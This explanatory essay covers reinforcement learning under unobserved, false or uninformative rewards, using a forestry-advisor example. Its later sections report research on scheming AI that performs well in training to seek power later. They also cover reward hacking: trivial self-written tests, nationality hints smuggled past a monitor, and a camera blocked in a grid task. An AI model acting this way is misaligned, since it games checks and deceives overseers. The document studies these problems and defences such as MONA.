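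They compared the method with five others in several small worlds under different monitors. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and another revealed rewards only after a sequence of correct actions that incurred a penalty. The new method was the only one to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs under every monitor. Plain optimism did best when all rewards were visible and nothing was random, but it failed when rewards were hidden at random.

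### Assuming the worst about the rest

This kind of exploration offers no guarantee when some rewards never appear. Kazemipour and colleagues instead aim for the *minimax-optimal* policy, the one that does best if every reward the agent can never see is as bad as possible. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the treasure chest is there.

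An agent that assumed the worst about unseen rewards from the start would never find out which ones it could see with some effort. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In the first, the agent gets credit only for revealing rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the second, it pursues the task and assumes the worst about any reward it still hasn't seen. The first kind becomes rarer over time.

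They prove the first bound on how long such learning takes. It caps the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the minimax-optimal policy, and it grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing a reward that can be seen at all. If a working monitor shows rewards 5 per cent of the time instead of always, the bound is twenty times higher. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

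The new algorithm beat the 2024 exploration method on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and matched it on the other five. In a further test, some cells had rewards that were never visible. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, while the older method kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guesses. The older method would also have learned to avoid them eventually if its initial guesses had been pessimistic. When the new algorithm was given a description of how the monitor worked, it needed about 30 per cent fewer steps. However, the test favoured pessimism because the hidden rewards were the worst possible, −10. The algorithm would have avoided those cells even if they had held high rewards.

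Pessimism also helps only when choosing between a known option and an unknown one. If one of the agency's two seed sources had a fifty-year record and the other had none, assuming the worst would favour the one with the record. If neither has a record, the agency has to assume that disease kills both, and they tie again.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

All of these algorithms keep a separate entry for each state, so they can't apply what they learn in one state to another. A neural network can estimate the reward in an unmonitored state from similar monitored states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. A table for this small task would need more than 10^18 entries.

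In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This task is formally unsolvable, because the robot can't rule out that watering plants on the right side is a mistake. But the network had learned to predict rewards from what the plants looked like, and the robot looked after the plants about equally well on both sides.

The next experiment added four cacti to the unmonitored half, and watering a cactus gave a reward of −1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often, and nothing it saw could correct this. The mathematics of the unsolvable case is the same in both experiments. The robot did well in the plain half-room but badly with the cacti because it guessed that similar things have similar rewards, which was true only in the first experiment.

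The researchers then tried to make the robot cautious. This time it saw both ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, and the other half also contained new kinds of plants. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models agreed about familiar plants but disagreed about unfamiliar ones. To train the most cautious policy, the researchers repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved the policy against the worst one. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind of plant about 4 times per episode (though this varied widely between runs), more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half. The cautious policy reduced this to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants somewhat more than before.

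This kind of caution is useful if the models disagree where they are wrong, but not if all 500 make the same mistake. It also doesn't reveal whether the new plants needed water. For the planting advisor, it could mean recommending less of any species unlike those in the agency's records. But the two seed sources look identical in all of those records, so the models would agree about them.

### Feedback that is wrong

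Feedback can be false as well as missing. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents that may receive false rewards in some states, for instance because a sensor is broken or the agent has interfered with it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets feedback only about the state it is in. If that state produces a false high reward, no other feedback contradicts it, so an agent that seeks high rewards will tend to settle there. They prove that without limits on where and how rewards can be false, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

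Feedback about *other* states helps because the agent can compare reports. Suppose at most q states give false reports, and 2q + 1 different states report on the same state. At least q + 1 of those reports are true, so the majority value is correct. With two bad states, five reports are enough. A single report is enough if it comes from a state the agent knows to be reliable.

A two-year count on a plot of nursery saplings is vulnerable feedback, because planting the saplings itself makes the count misleading. The agency could also ask a nursery that has grown the same stock for longer, or the owner of a twenty-year-old plantation. This works only if false reports are in the minority. If five foresters give false reports because they learned from the same outdated manual, all five count as false reports.

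### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Another way to deal with wrong feedback is to work out what the evaluator thought they were judging. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues explained how training can lead to deceptive inflation when raters see only part of what the AI does. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose correcting for the rater's mistaken beliefs. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only hovering in front of it, and they rated it highly. If the developers knew this, they could credit the good rating to grasping, which the people believed they saw, and not to hovering.

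In Lang and Forré's model, a person judges behaviour by its *features*, such as "the ball is in the hand". Each feature has a value to the person, and a behaviour is worth the sum of those values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The person's feedback uses the same values but the wrong weights, because it depends on the features they *believe* are present. A *human belief model* lists the features, each behaviour's actual weights, and the weights the person would believe after each observation. Developers who have this model and the feedback can try to solve for the values.

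Suppose a forester cares about two features of a young plot, sound roots (worth 10) and height (worth 2), but can't see the roots and always assumes they are sound. The forester rates a plot of tall saplings 12 and a plot of small seedlings 10. But the saplings have cramped roots and are worth only 2, so training on the ratings would favour the worse plot. If the agency knows what the forester believes, it can infer from the seedlings' rating that sound roots are worth 10, and from the difference between the ratings that height is worth 2. It can then score each plot by its real features, which gives 10 for the seedlings and 2 for the saplings.

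But if the forester had seen only plots with tall trees, every rating would be 12. Roots could be worth 10 and height 2, or the other way round, and the two possibilities rank the plots in opposite orders. This is the ambiguity that can remain even if we know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no such ambiguity about the value of any possible behaviour. It is enough that every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator would believe in after some observation. The beliefs can be false, as long as they are varied enough to meet this condition. In the forester's case, the forester never believes that a plot is "tall with bad roots", but that combination equals "tall with sound roots" minus "short with sound roots", so its value is 12 − 10 = 2.

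The individual values don't all have to be identifiable either. If tall trees always had sound roots and short trees never did, only the sum of the two values would matter, and the ratings of tall plots would be enough to identify it.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can write down a real person's features and beliefs exactly. They show that developers can use a less exact model instead if it is complete and *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the features that people use. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments on real evaluators. It also assumes that people can give exact numerical ratings, although Lang and Forré treat comparisons in a special case.

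More importantly for unobservable outcomes, the method requires someone or something that knows the real features. It could help the agency if its advisor can detect cramped roots and the foresters can't, but it doesn't help with disease resistance at thirty years if neither the advisor nor the foresters know which trees will have it.

### What a testable objective would leave out

The agency could restate its objective as the score that a named inspection would give a plot fifty years after planting. It could add quicker tests related to the same result, such as digging up some saplings and exposing young trees from both seed sources to the disease in a greenhouse. The greenhouse test would help most, because it could reveal a difference between the two seed sources that the seedling count can't. It would make part of an unsolvable problem solvable, and the agency could then use what is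 known about exploration to decide how many trees to use in the test.

The fifty-year inspection would still come too late. If the agency replaces it with a ten-year inspection, the advisor gets feedback sooner, but the inspection is again a proxy, with all the risks of one. The greenhouse test is also a proxy, since a tree might resist the disease in a pot but not on a hillside.

The agency also has to know what to test for. If nobody has thought of the disease, no greenhouse test for it will appear in the objective, and the advisor will treat the two seed sources as equal. Kosoy's theorem guarantees a test for each reward function, but someone has to define the reward function first.

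Finally, a landowner may want something no inspection could verify, such as for the wood to stay exactly as a grandparent would have wished. An agency that follows this approach has to replace the wish with something an inspector could check, such as a list of species from an old letter, or tell the landowner that the advisor will ignore it.

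## What training does when the reward is uninformative or never earned

No learner could reliably pick the right oak seed source from two-year counts alone. If the agency skips the greenhouse test and trains the advisor only on those counts, training might leave the advisor's choice of seed unchanged or change it for reasons unrelated to the old forest. The result depends on whether the reward varies independently of the advisor's choices or never arrives.

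### Why the average update is zero

Policy gradient methods change a policy's parameters in proportion to

r · ∇ log π(a)

Here r is the reward, π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the parameters that most increases that probability. A reward of 2 produces an update twice as large as a reward of 1 would.

Suppose r has the same distribution whatever the action. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

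E[ r · ∇ log π(a) ] = E[r] · E[ ∇ log π(a) ]

The second factor is always zero. To see why, weight each action by its probability and use the fact that π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a):

E[ ∇ log π(a) ] = Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the pushes towards different actions cancel on average. This holds for a policy of any size, including a large neural network.

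However, the reward has to be independent of the whole action. If the advisor recommends seed and spacing together, and the spacing affects the count, the average update isn't zero. Training on spacing could then also shift the choice of seed, because both choices depend on the same parameters.

Even a weak link between action and reward can give training a direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of training with faulty automatic checkers. When the errors are random, the learning signal is proportional to the chance that a right answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. In one study it cites, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which reduces this difference from 1 to 0.2. A Qwen model's score on a maths test still rose from about 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without flips. With half the questions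 flipped, the difference is zero, and the model did not learn. A Llama model collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, so some models tolerate much less noise than the formula suggests. If disease-resistant oaks survived their first two years even slightly more often, the counts would push the advisor towards them.

### How coin flips move a policy

An average of zero doesn't mean that each update is zero. Suppose the advisor only has to choose between seed sources A and B, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of A:

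p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

For this policy, ∇ log π(a) is 1 − p when it picks A and −p when it picks B. We start with θ at 0, so p is 0.5. The advisor makes two attempts at a time, and a separate coin flip gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. We then subtract the pair's average from each reward and divide by the pair's standard deviation, as many current methods do. The attempts score +1 and −1 if their rewards differ, and both score 0 if their rewards are equal.

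| What happens | Chance | Change in θ (step size 1) | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts pick the same source | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| They pick different sources but get equal rewards | 1/4 | 0 | 50% |
| They differ, and only A gets the reward | 1/8 | +½ | 62% |
| They differ, and only B gets the reward | 1/8 | −½ | 38% |

The average change in θ is zero, which matches the derivation. But one batch in four changes the policy, and the next update starts from the new position, so the changes accumulate as a random walk. Larger batches and smaller steps slow the walk but don't stop it. It also slows as the policy approaches certainty, because the two attempts then rarely differ. An advisor can therefore keep a strong preference for one seed source for a long time without any count to support it.

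### Rewards that the policy never earns

Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which works like the example but with larger groups. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer gets the same reward, every score is zero and the group produces no update.

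Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each group has eight attempts. All eight fail with probability 0.999⁸, or about 99.2 per cent, so only about one group in 125 produces an update. In a group with one success, the success scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the successful answer more likely. Learning is slow at first and speeds up as successes become more common. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, about one group in 125,000 contains a success, and most training runs would end before finding many.

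In contrast to the coin flips, this failure leaves the policy where it was, apart from any side effects of training on other problems.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models only for producing one exact line from a film.

| Model | Chance of the line before training | After training |
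|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing from the training. But after Clay and colleagues taught it to produce the line 43 per cent of the time, the same training raised the rate to 100 per cent.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar limit for simplified language models with one right answer to each question. If a model gives that answer with probability α, the number of attempts training needs grows roughly as 1/α. A model that guesses blindly at an answer of N tokens, with k options for each token, has α = 1/k^N, or one in 10²⁰ for 20 tokens with ten options each. They show that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from final answers can improve much on the pretrained model without an exponential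 number of attempts.

If training rewards each correct step, the requirement no longer grows exponentially. It grows at most in proportion to N times k, which is 200 in this example before other factors. Clay and colleagues found a similar effect with one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. A Qwen model solved it in 4 per cent of attempts before training and 10 per cent after training on the final answer alone. With partial credit for five parts of the solution, it reached 92 per cent. This is good evidence that reinforcement can teach behaviour that a model almost never produced before. However, Clay and colleagues could give partial credit only because they already knew the solution. Nobody can verify which two-year states lead to a healthy forest in fifty years, so partial credit for the advisor would be another proxy.

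Developers can also reward variety. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard methods make no progress if the starting model almost never earns a reward. The paper adds a bonus for answers whose internal representations differ from those of the other answers in the group. On one set of competition problems, a model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts per problem as an ordinarily trained model with 256. Such a bonus helps a model find rewards that some attempt could earn, but it would not help the advisor with the old forest, because no attempt earns a reward for the forest before training ends.

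### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that coin-flip rewards substantially improved a good model, though we would expect them to do more harm than good if they only produced a random walk. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and replaced the usual check on its answers with other rewards. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems on which it had scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

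| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

When each answer's chance of a reward was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2, accuracy still eventually rose by at least 15 points, even though about 98 per cent of the 16-answer groups would have produced no update. When the chance was zero, nothing changed. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, mostly gained little or got worse with random rewards.

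Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers included code, although it couldn't run any, and those answers were right much more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. To check that the code mattered, they made the model start every answer with a statement that it would use Python. This raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same opening lowered one Llama model's score by about 22 points.

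In another of their tests, meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen's score from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent, nearly as much as training on coin-flip rewards did. The original score therefore seems to have understated what the model could already do, which makes the gain from random rewards look less impressive. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples.

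### Clipping, contamination or model strength?

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is *clipping*. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those updates can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024. Above the ceiling, the algorithm discards updates that would raise the probability but keeps those that would lower it. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which it cannot reach. The average update is therefore no longer zero, and it favours whatever the model already tends to write.

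When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, though individual runs varied widely and some still reached high scores, as we would expect from a random walk. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it can't account for the gains. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. Shao and colleagues would agree with the last point, because on their account clipping helps only if the model's common habits are good. But the two papers disagree about whether the effect is strong enough to matter.

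The contamination explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Contamination fits the finding that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the models' release. But that competition has only 30 questions, and they may have been too unfamiliar for Qwen's usual methods to work. Qwen also kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar questions changed, which memorized final answers can't explain.

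Chen and colleagues favour model strength as the explanation. They report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and argue that an accurate model gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so training on random rewards harms it less. This is a better explanation of why strong models aren't harmed than of why they improve. Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO scores average to zero within each group, so if most of the answers it reinforces are right, most of the answers it penalises are right too.

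### What the 2026 experiments add

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the model-strength explanation by training two versions of OLMo-2 on identical data. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen text. Each version wrote a set of answers to maths problems. Mao and colleagues attached random rewards to the answers and trained both versions on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

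| Who wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. The problems were newly generated, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains either. An OLMo2 model also improved under random rewards here, so the earlier failures don't apply to the whole family.

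The rise to 80 per cent was an exception among the 16 runs trained with random rewards. The runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of those points. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The result for the later version, which was trained on its own answers, is stronger evidence of a general tendency to improve.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one model's accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in its best run. When the whole prompt was random, its accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The instruction contains no answers, but it presumably leads the model to write as it does for maths, and random rewards can then strengthen some of those habits.

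Clay and colleagues found that the range of prompts also matters. Random rewards on 100 maths prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in the original experiment. Random rewards on 10,000 varied chat prompts barely changed its score on one maths test and lowered it on another. OLMo 3's scores on maths, general knowledge and instruction-following tests collapsed with the varied prompts. With the 100 maths prompts, its general knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by only 2 or 3 points, but its score on school-level maths fell from 86 to about 32 per cent.

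Clay and colleagues think that in both narrow results the model became more certain of answers it already tended to give, which helps if those answers are good. But OLMo 3 was right 86 per cent of the time before training, so on this account it should have improved. Its result also counts against the idea that accuracy protects a model from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi treat the dispute as open, which seems right. Clipping probably contributes to Qwen's gains, and contamination may inflate them on older tests, but neither lets us predict which models will improve and which will break.

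### Where the direction comes from

Whichever explanation is right, the direction doesn't come from the objective. If the agency wanted short-lived forests instead, training on coin flips would go the same way, because the rewards don't depend on the objective. Reversing a reward that the policy never earns also changes nothing, since every attempt would then earn it and GRPO would still make no update.

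The no-guidance view is therefore right that this training doesn't steer a model toward the objective, but the training can still change the model. It can make existing habits more common, as it did with Qwen's use of code, or ruin abilities the model already had. An advisor whose forestry manuals mostly mention one seed source might recommend that source almost every time after training on the counts. The agency could train ten copies and check whether they agree, but if all ten started from the same model, their agreement might come from the manuals rather than the counts.

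Information can also enter after training. If the agency trains sixteen advisors and keeps the one that does best on records from old plantations, the records influence the result even though they never affected a reward. Similarly, identifying Mao and colleagues' best runs required a test with known answers.

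## Whether outcomes after the episode can shape a policy

The forest's condition in fifty years can't affect an update the agency makes today. But training can still give the advisor a goal about that future forest, and the agency can reward a forecast of its condition long before anyone sees the forest in that state. Some training methods also respond to later outcomes than their developers intend, although never to outcomes after training ends.

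### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training could produce systems that score well in order to gain power later. Such systems need goals that extend past the end of the episode, so he has to define where an episode ends. The *intuitive episode* is a natural unit, such as a chess game or a conversation with a user, that the developers choose and score when it ends. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training directly penalises a policy for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

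Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. No update in that run can depend on an action's effects more than six months later, so the incentivised episode is at most six months. The episode can also be much shorter than the training run. If the agency trains the advisor for ten years but counts each plot's seedlings only once, two years after planting, nothing that happens on a plot after its count affects training.

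Suppose two worlds are identical until training ends, and then the oak disease spreads in one and dies out in the other. Every training update was the same in both worlds, so the two advisors are identical too.

This limit on outcomes after the episode doesn't prevent a system from learning goals about them. Suppose developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to maximise the coins it gets in ten minutes, or the coins it gets over all time. If training never offers a way to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals can earn the same reward. Which goal the system learns is a separate question about generalisation. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a system that wants reward on the episode must want reward over all time, because training never directly pushed it to want reward over all time.

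### Why a goal might extend past the episode

One reason training might produce a goal that extends past the episode is that such a goal can be simpler. A system that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, with no time limit, since a goal that expires after five minutes needs an extra condition. Carlsmith suggests that the simpler goal might even lead to more reward, if it frees up resources for the task.

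Another is *slack*, meaning that training tolerates some policies that earn less than the maximum reward. A system with a long-term goal might waste a little effort on distant results and still survive training.

Carlsmith also compares training with evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so can't have selected for effects a trillion years away. Some people care about such effects anyway, often because they reflected on a mix of shorter-term desires and decided what they wanted. This shows that a selection process can produce goals about times long after the selection happened. It's weak evidence that AI training will do so. Carlsmith points out that many people never reflect this way, and that those who do often still choose short-term goals.

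He gives more weight to a difference in how systems might measure time. A system might learn to finish each task within 100 clicks, because that is its limit in training. But 100 clicks could take a minute or a month, so a limit of this kind may not keep the system's goal within the episode.

The main counterargument is that a long-term goal lowers the system's score whenever the system pursues it at the expense of the task. The maths system, for example, would earn nothing if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers can also set up such choices on purpose, by offering fewer coins now in exchange for more later and training against any system that accepts. Carlsmith expects this to work fairly well on systems that don't yet understand that they are in training. A system that does understand might refuse the offer so that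 training doesn't change its long-term goal.

Training might also extend the time horizon of a system's goal, since a system that scores well in order to gain power later would earn high reward. However, training moves in small steps, and each step generally has to raise the reward. A slightly longer horizon may not change the system's behaviour, in which case it wouldn't raise the reward. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in the hope of making him devoted to the far future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that training could extend the horizon this way, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a network with so many parameters.

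Longer episodes might make long-term goals more likely too. A system trained on month-long tasks practices predicting and planning for later results, and Carlsmith thinks this could make a goal about the indefinite future easier to form. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition.

### The objection that the concept is confused

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the incentivised episode is a confused concept, because by definition we know only that events after training can't influence training, not which goals the events during training will favour. The commenter thought "incentivising episode" would be a better name.

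In the commenter's example, developers can read a network's internal workings very well. They choose a time t and reward any internal pattern that suggests the system cares about what happens after t. All the rewards arrive before t, but they push the system hard towards a goal about later events. It would be odd to define direct pressure in a way that excludes this training. According to the commenter, what matters is how reliably a goal goes together with reward, not how direct the link is.

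This objection seems right about goals. Carlsmith had already accepted that a longer-term goal can sometimes earn more reward, and that it is then natural to speak of direct pressure towards that goal. But the causal limit still applies. In the two worlds with and without the disease, the agency could train both advisors to care about old forests, but it couldn't make one better informed about the disease than the other.

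### An agent that plays against its past self

Developers can also be wrong about the time span over which their training optimizes reward. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent, so always giving earns 10 a day and always taking earns only 1. Even if the developers treat each day as a separate episode, the agent could learn to give if training in fact optimizes reward across days.

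Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran an experiment of this kind with smaller payoffs. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learning rule ignored all later rewards, and they expected the agent to defect.

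With a plain policy gradient method, the agent almost always defected. Part of the reward at each step comes from the previous action. The current action can't change that part, so it contributes nothing to the update on average, just as a coin-flip reward would. Only the ½ that the agent loses by cooperating has a consistent effect, and it favours defecting.

Carlsmith wasn't sure this reasoning was complete. An agent that inherits a good day gets more reward than it expected, and he wondered whether this would reinforce the policy that led to the good day. The unexpected reward instead reinforces whichever action the agent takes that day, and for a policy gradient method, these effects cancel on average.

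*Q-learning* instead estimates how much reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, the estimate was the average of past rewards for that action, and the agent chose at random 10 per cent of the time. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that keeps repeating the same action doesn't sample the table evenly. When it cooperates for a while, it mostly records the 0 in the bottom right. When it switches to defecting, it gets ½ once and then a string of −½, which lowers the average for defecting until cooperating has the higher average again.

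In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent settled into mostly cooperating, and its estimates for both actions stayed close to −0.07. In the runs of this kind that Krueger and colleagues plotted, it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and the pattern lasted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, the agent always learned to defect unless they gave it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and made it begin as if it had just cooperated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a supposedly short-sighted method can reward investment in later steps, but not that Q-learning usually does.

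### Selection on top of training

*Population-based training* runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Krueger and colleagues judged each learner by its reward on the last step before the replacement. Large populations with frequent replacements often ended up cooperating without a special start, even though each learner still used the same short-sighted policy gradient.

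Suppose that five learners all cooperate and get 0. One of them starts to defect and gets ½, so the procedure copies it over a second learner. The copy inherits the benefit of the second learner's last act of cooperation and also gets ½, but only once. Soon both defectors get −½ because of their own earlier defections, while the cooperators still get 0, so the procedure starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. Learners that cooperate tend to score higher over time because each learner's score depends on its own recent actions.

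Krueger and colleagues also replaced the copying with a second policy gradient that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward. This also led to cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one step.

Their remedy was *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefit another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and a replacement after every step. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time under context swapping.

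The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, in which learners recommend news articles and their choices gradually change what readers like and which readers stay. Krueger and colleagues judged the learners only on how accurately they predicted readers' clicks. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the readership also changed faster and readers' interests shifted more. This extra change appeared only when the learners' accuracy was above about 60 per cent. The simulation was crude, and the researchers built in the readers' responses, but they had not asked the learners to make readers easier to predict.

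The forestry agency could run into the same problem if it trained twenty advisors in twenty counties and regularly copied the ones with the best recent counts. An advisor might do well because its earlier advice drove away landowners with difficult plots. The incentivised episode would then run across several seasons, even if the agency treated each count as a separate episode. But the agency can't choose which advisors to copy based on a forest that doesn't exist yet. The fifty-year outcome would affect selection only if the agency kept replacing its advisors for fifty years and compared the old plots.

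### Rewarding a forecast

An agency that can't wait for the result can ask someone to predict it. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who sees an action, forecasts how many gold coins it will eventually lead to, and rewards the system according to the forecast. If the forecasts were perfect, the updates would be the same as if the system were rewarded for the actual coins. He still doesn't count the later coins as part of the incentivised episode, because the forecast, rather than the coins, causes the update.

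For policy gradient methods, we can work out what a forecast transmits. Let V(a) be the true long-term value of an action and e(a) the error in the forecast, so that the reward is V(a) + e(a). The average update is then

E[ V(a) · ∇ log π(a) ] + E[ e(a) · ∇ log π(a) ]

The first term is the update the agency would get if it could see the future. The second term is zero if the error doesn't depend on the action. If foresters are 20 points too optimistic about every plan, or if their errors are random, training goes in the right direction on average, though random errors slow it down.

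Training on predicted outcomes goes wrong when the prediction error depends on the system's advice. Suppose foresters expect 70 per cent of plots planted with large nursery saplings to be healthy in fifty years, and 60 per cent of plots planted with small seedlings. They are right about the seedlings, but only 30 per cent of the sapling plots will be healthy. Training then favours recommending saplings by 10 percentage points, when it should favour seedlings by 30.

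A forecast can still carry information that a two-year count can't. For example, foresters who have seen greenhouse test results for the oak disease can give one seed source a better forecast today.

Carlsmith discusses a company that wants a system to maximise profit over the next year. It can't run enough year-long trials, so it rewards actions that seem likely to lead to profit. The system might come to pursue long-term profit or, as the proxy view predicts, good assessments. Carlsmith thinks forecasts also make it harder to tell long-term goals apart. A supervisor may correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years without noticing the harm it will do to other people. Someone who could see the company in three years would be more likely to notice it.

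### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of feedback into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it. For each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. It learns to maximise this sum for the current step only, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning it would also get credit for every later reward.

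MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer at the current step.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. The first two used versions of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. The third was a simple grid.

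| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, and code that passes them without solving the problem | Better code, though with a lower training score |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hints about nationality hidden in the wording | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
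| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box and push both boxes in | Push one box in |

In the loan task, the researchers made the "right" decision depend only on nationality, which the applicant's cash flow predicted only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The ordinary agent soon stopped triggering the monitor, but it still made the "right" decision more often than the permitted information allowed. When the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English and left the finances alone, the agent described those finances more negatively. MONA got about the best score possible without nationality.

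In both language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could affect how the agent learned the first. This is strong evidence that cutting off later outcomes can change what a policy learns. In these tasks the change was an improvement because the later reward was faulty.

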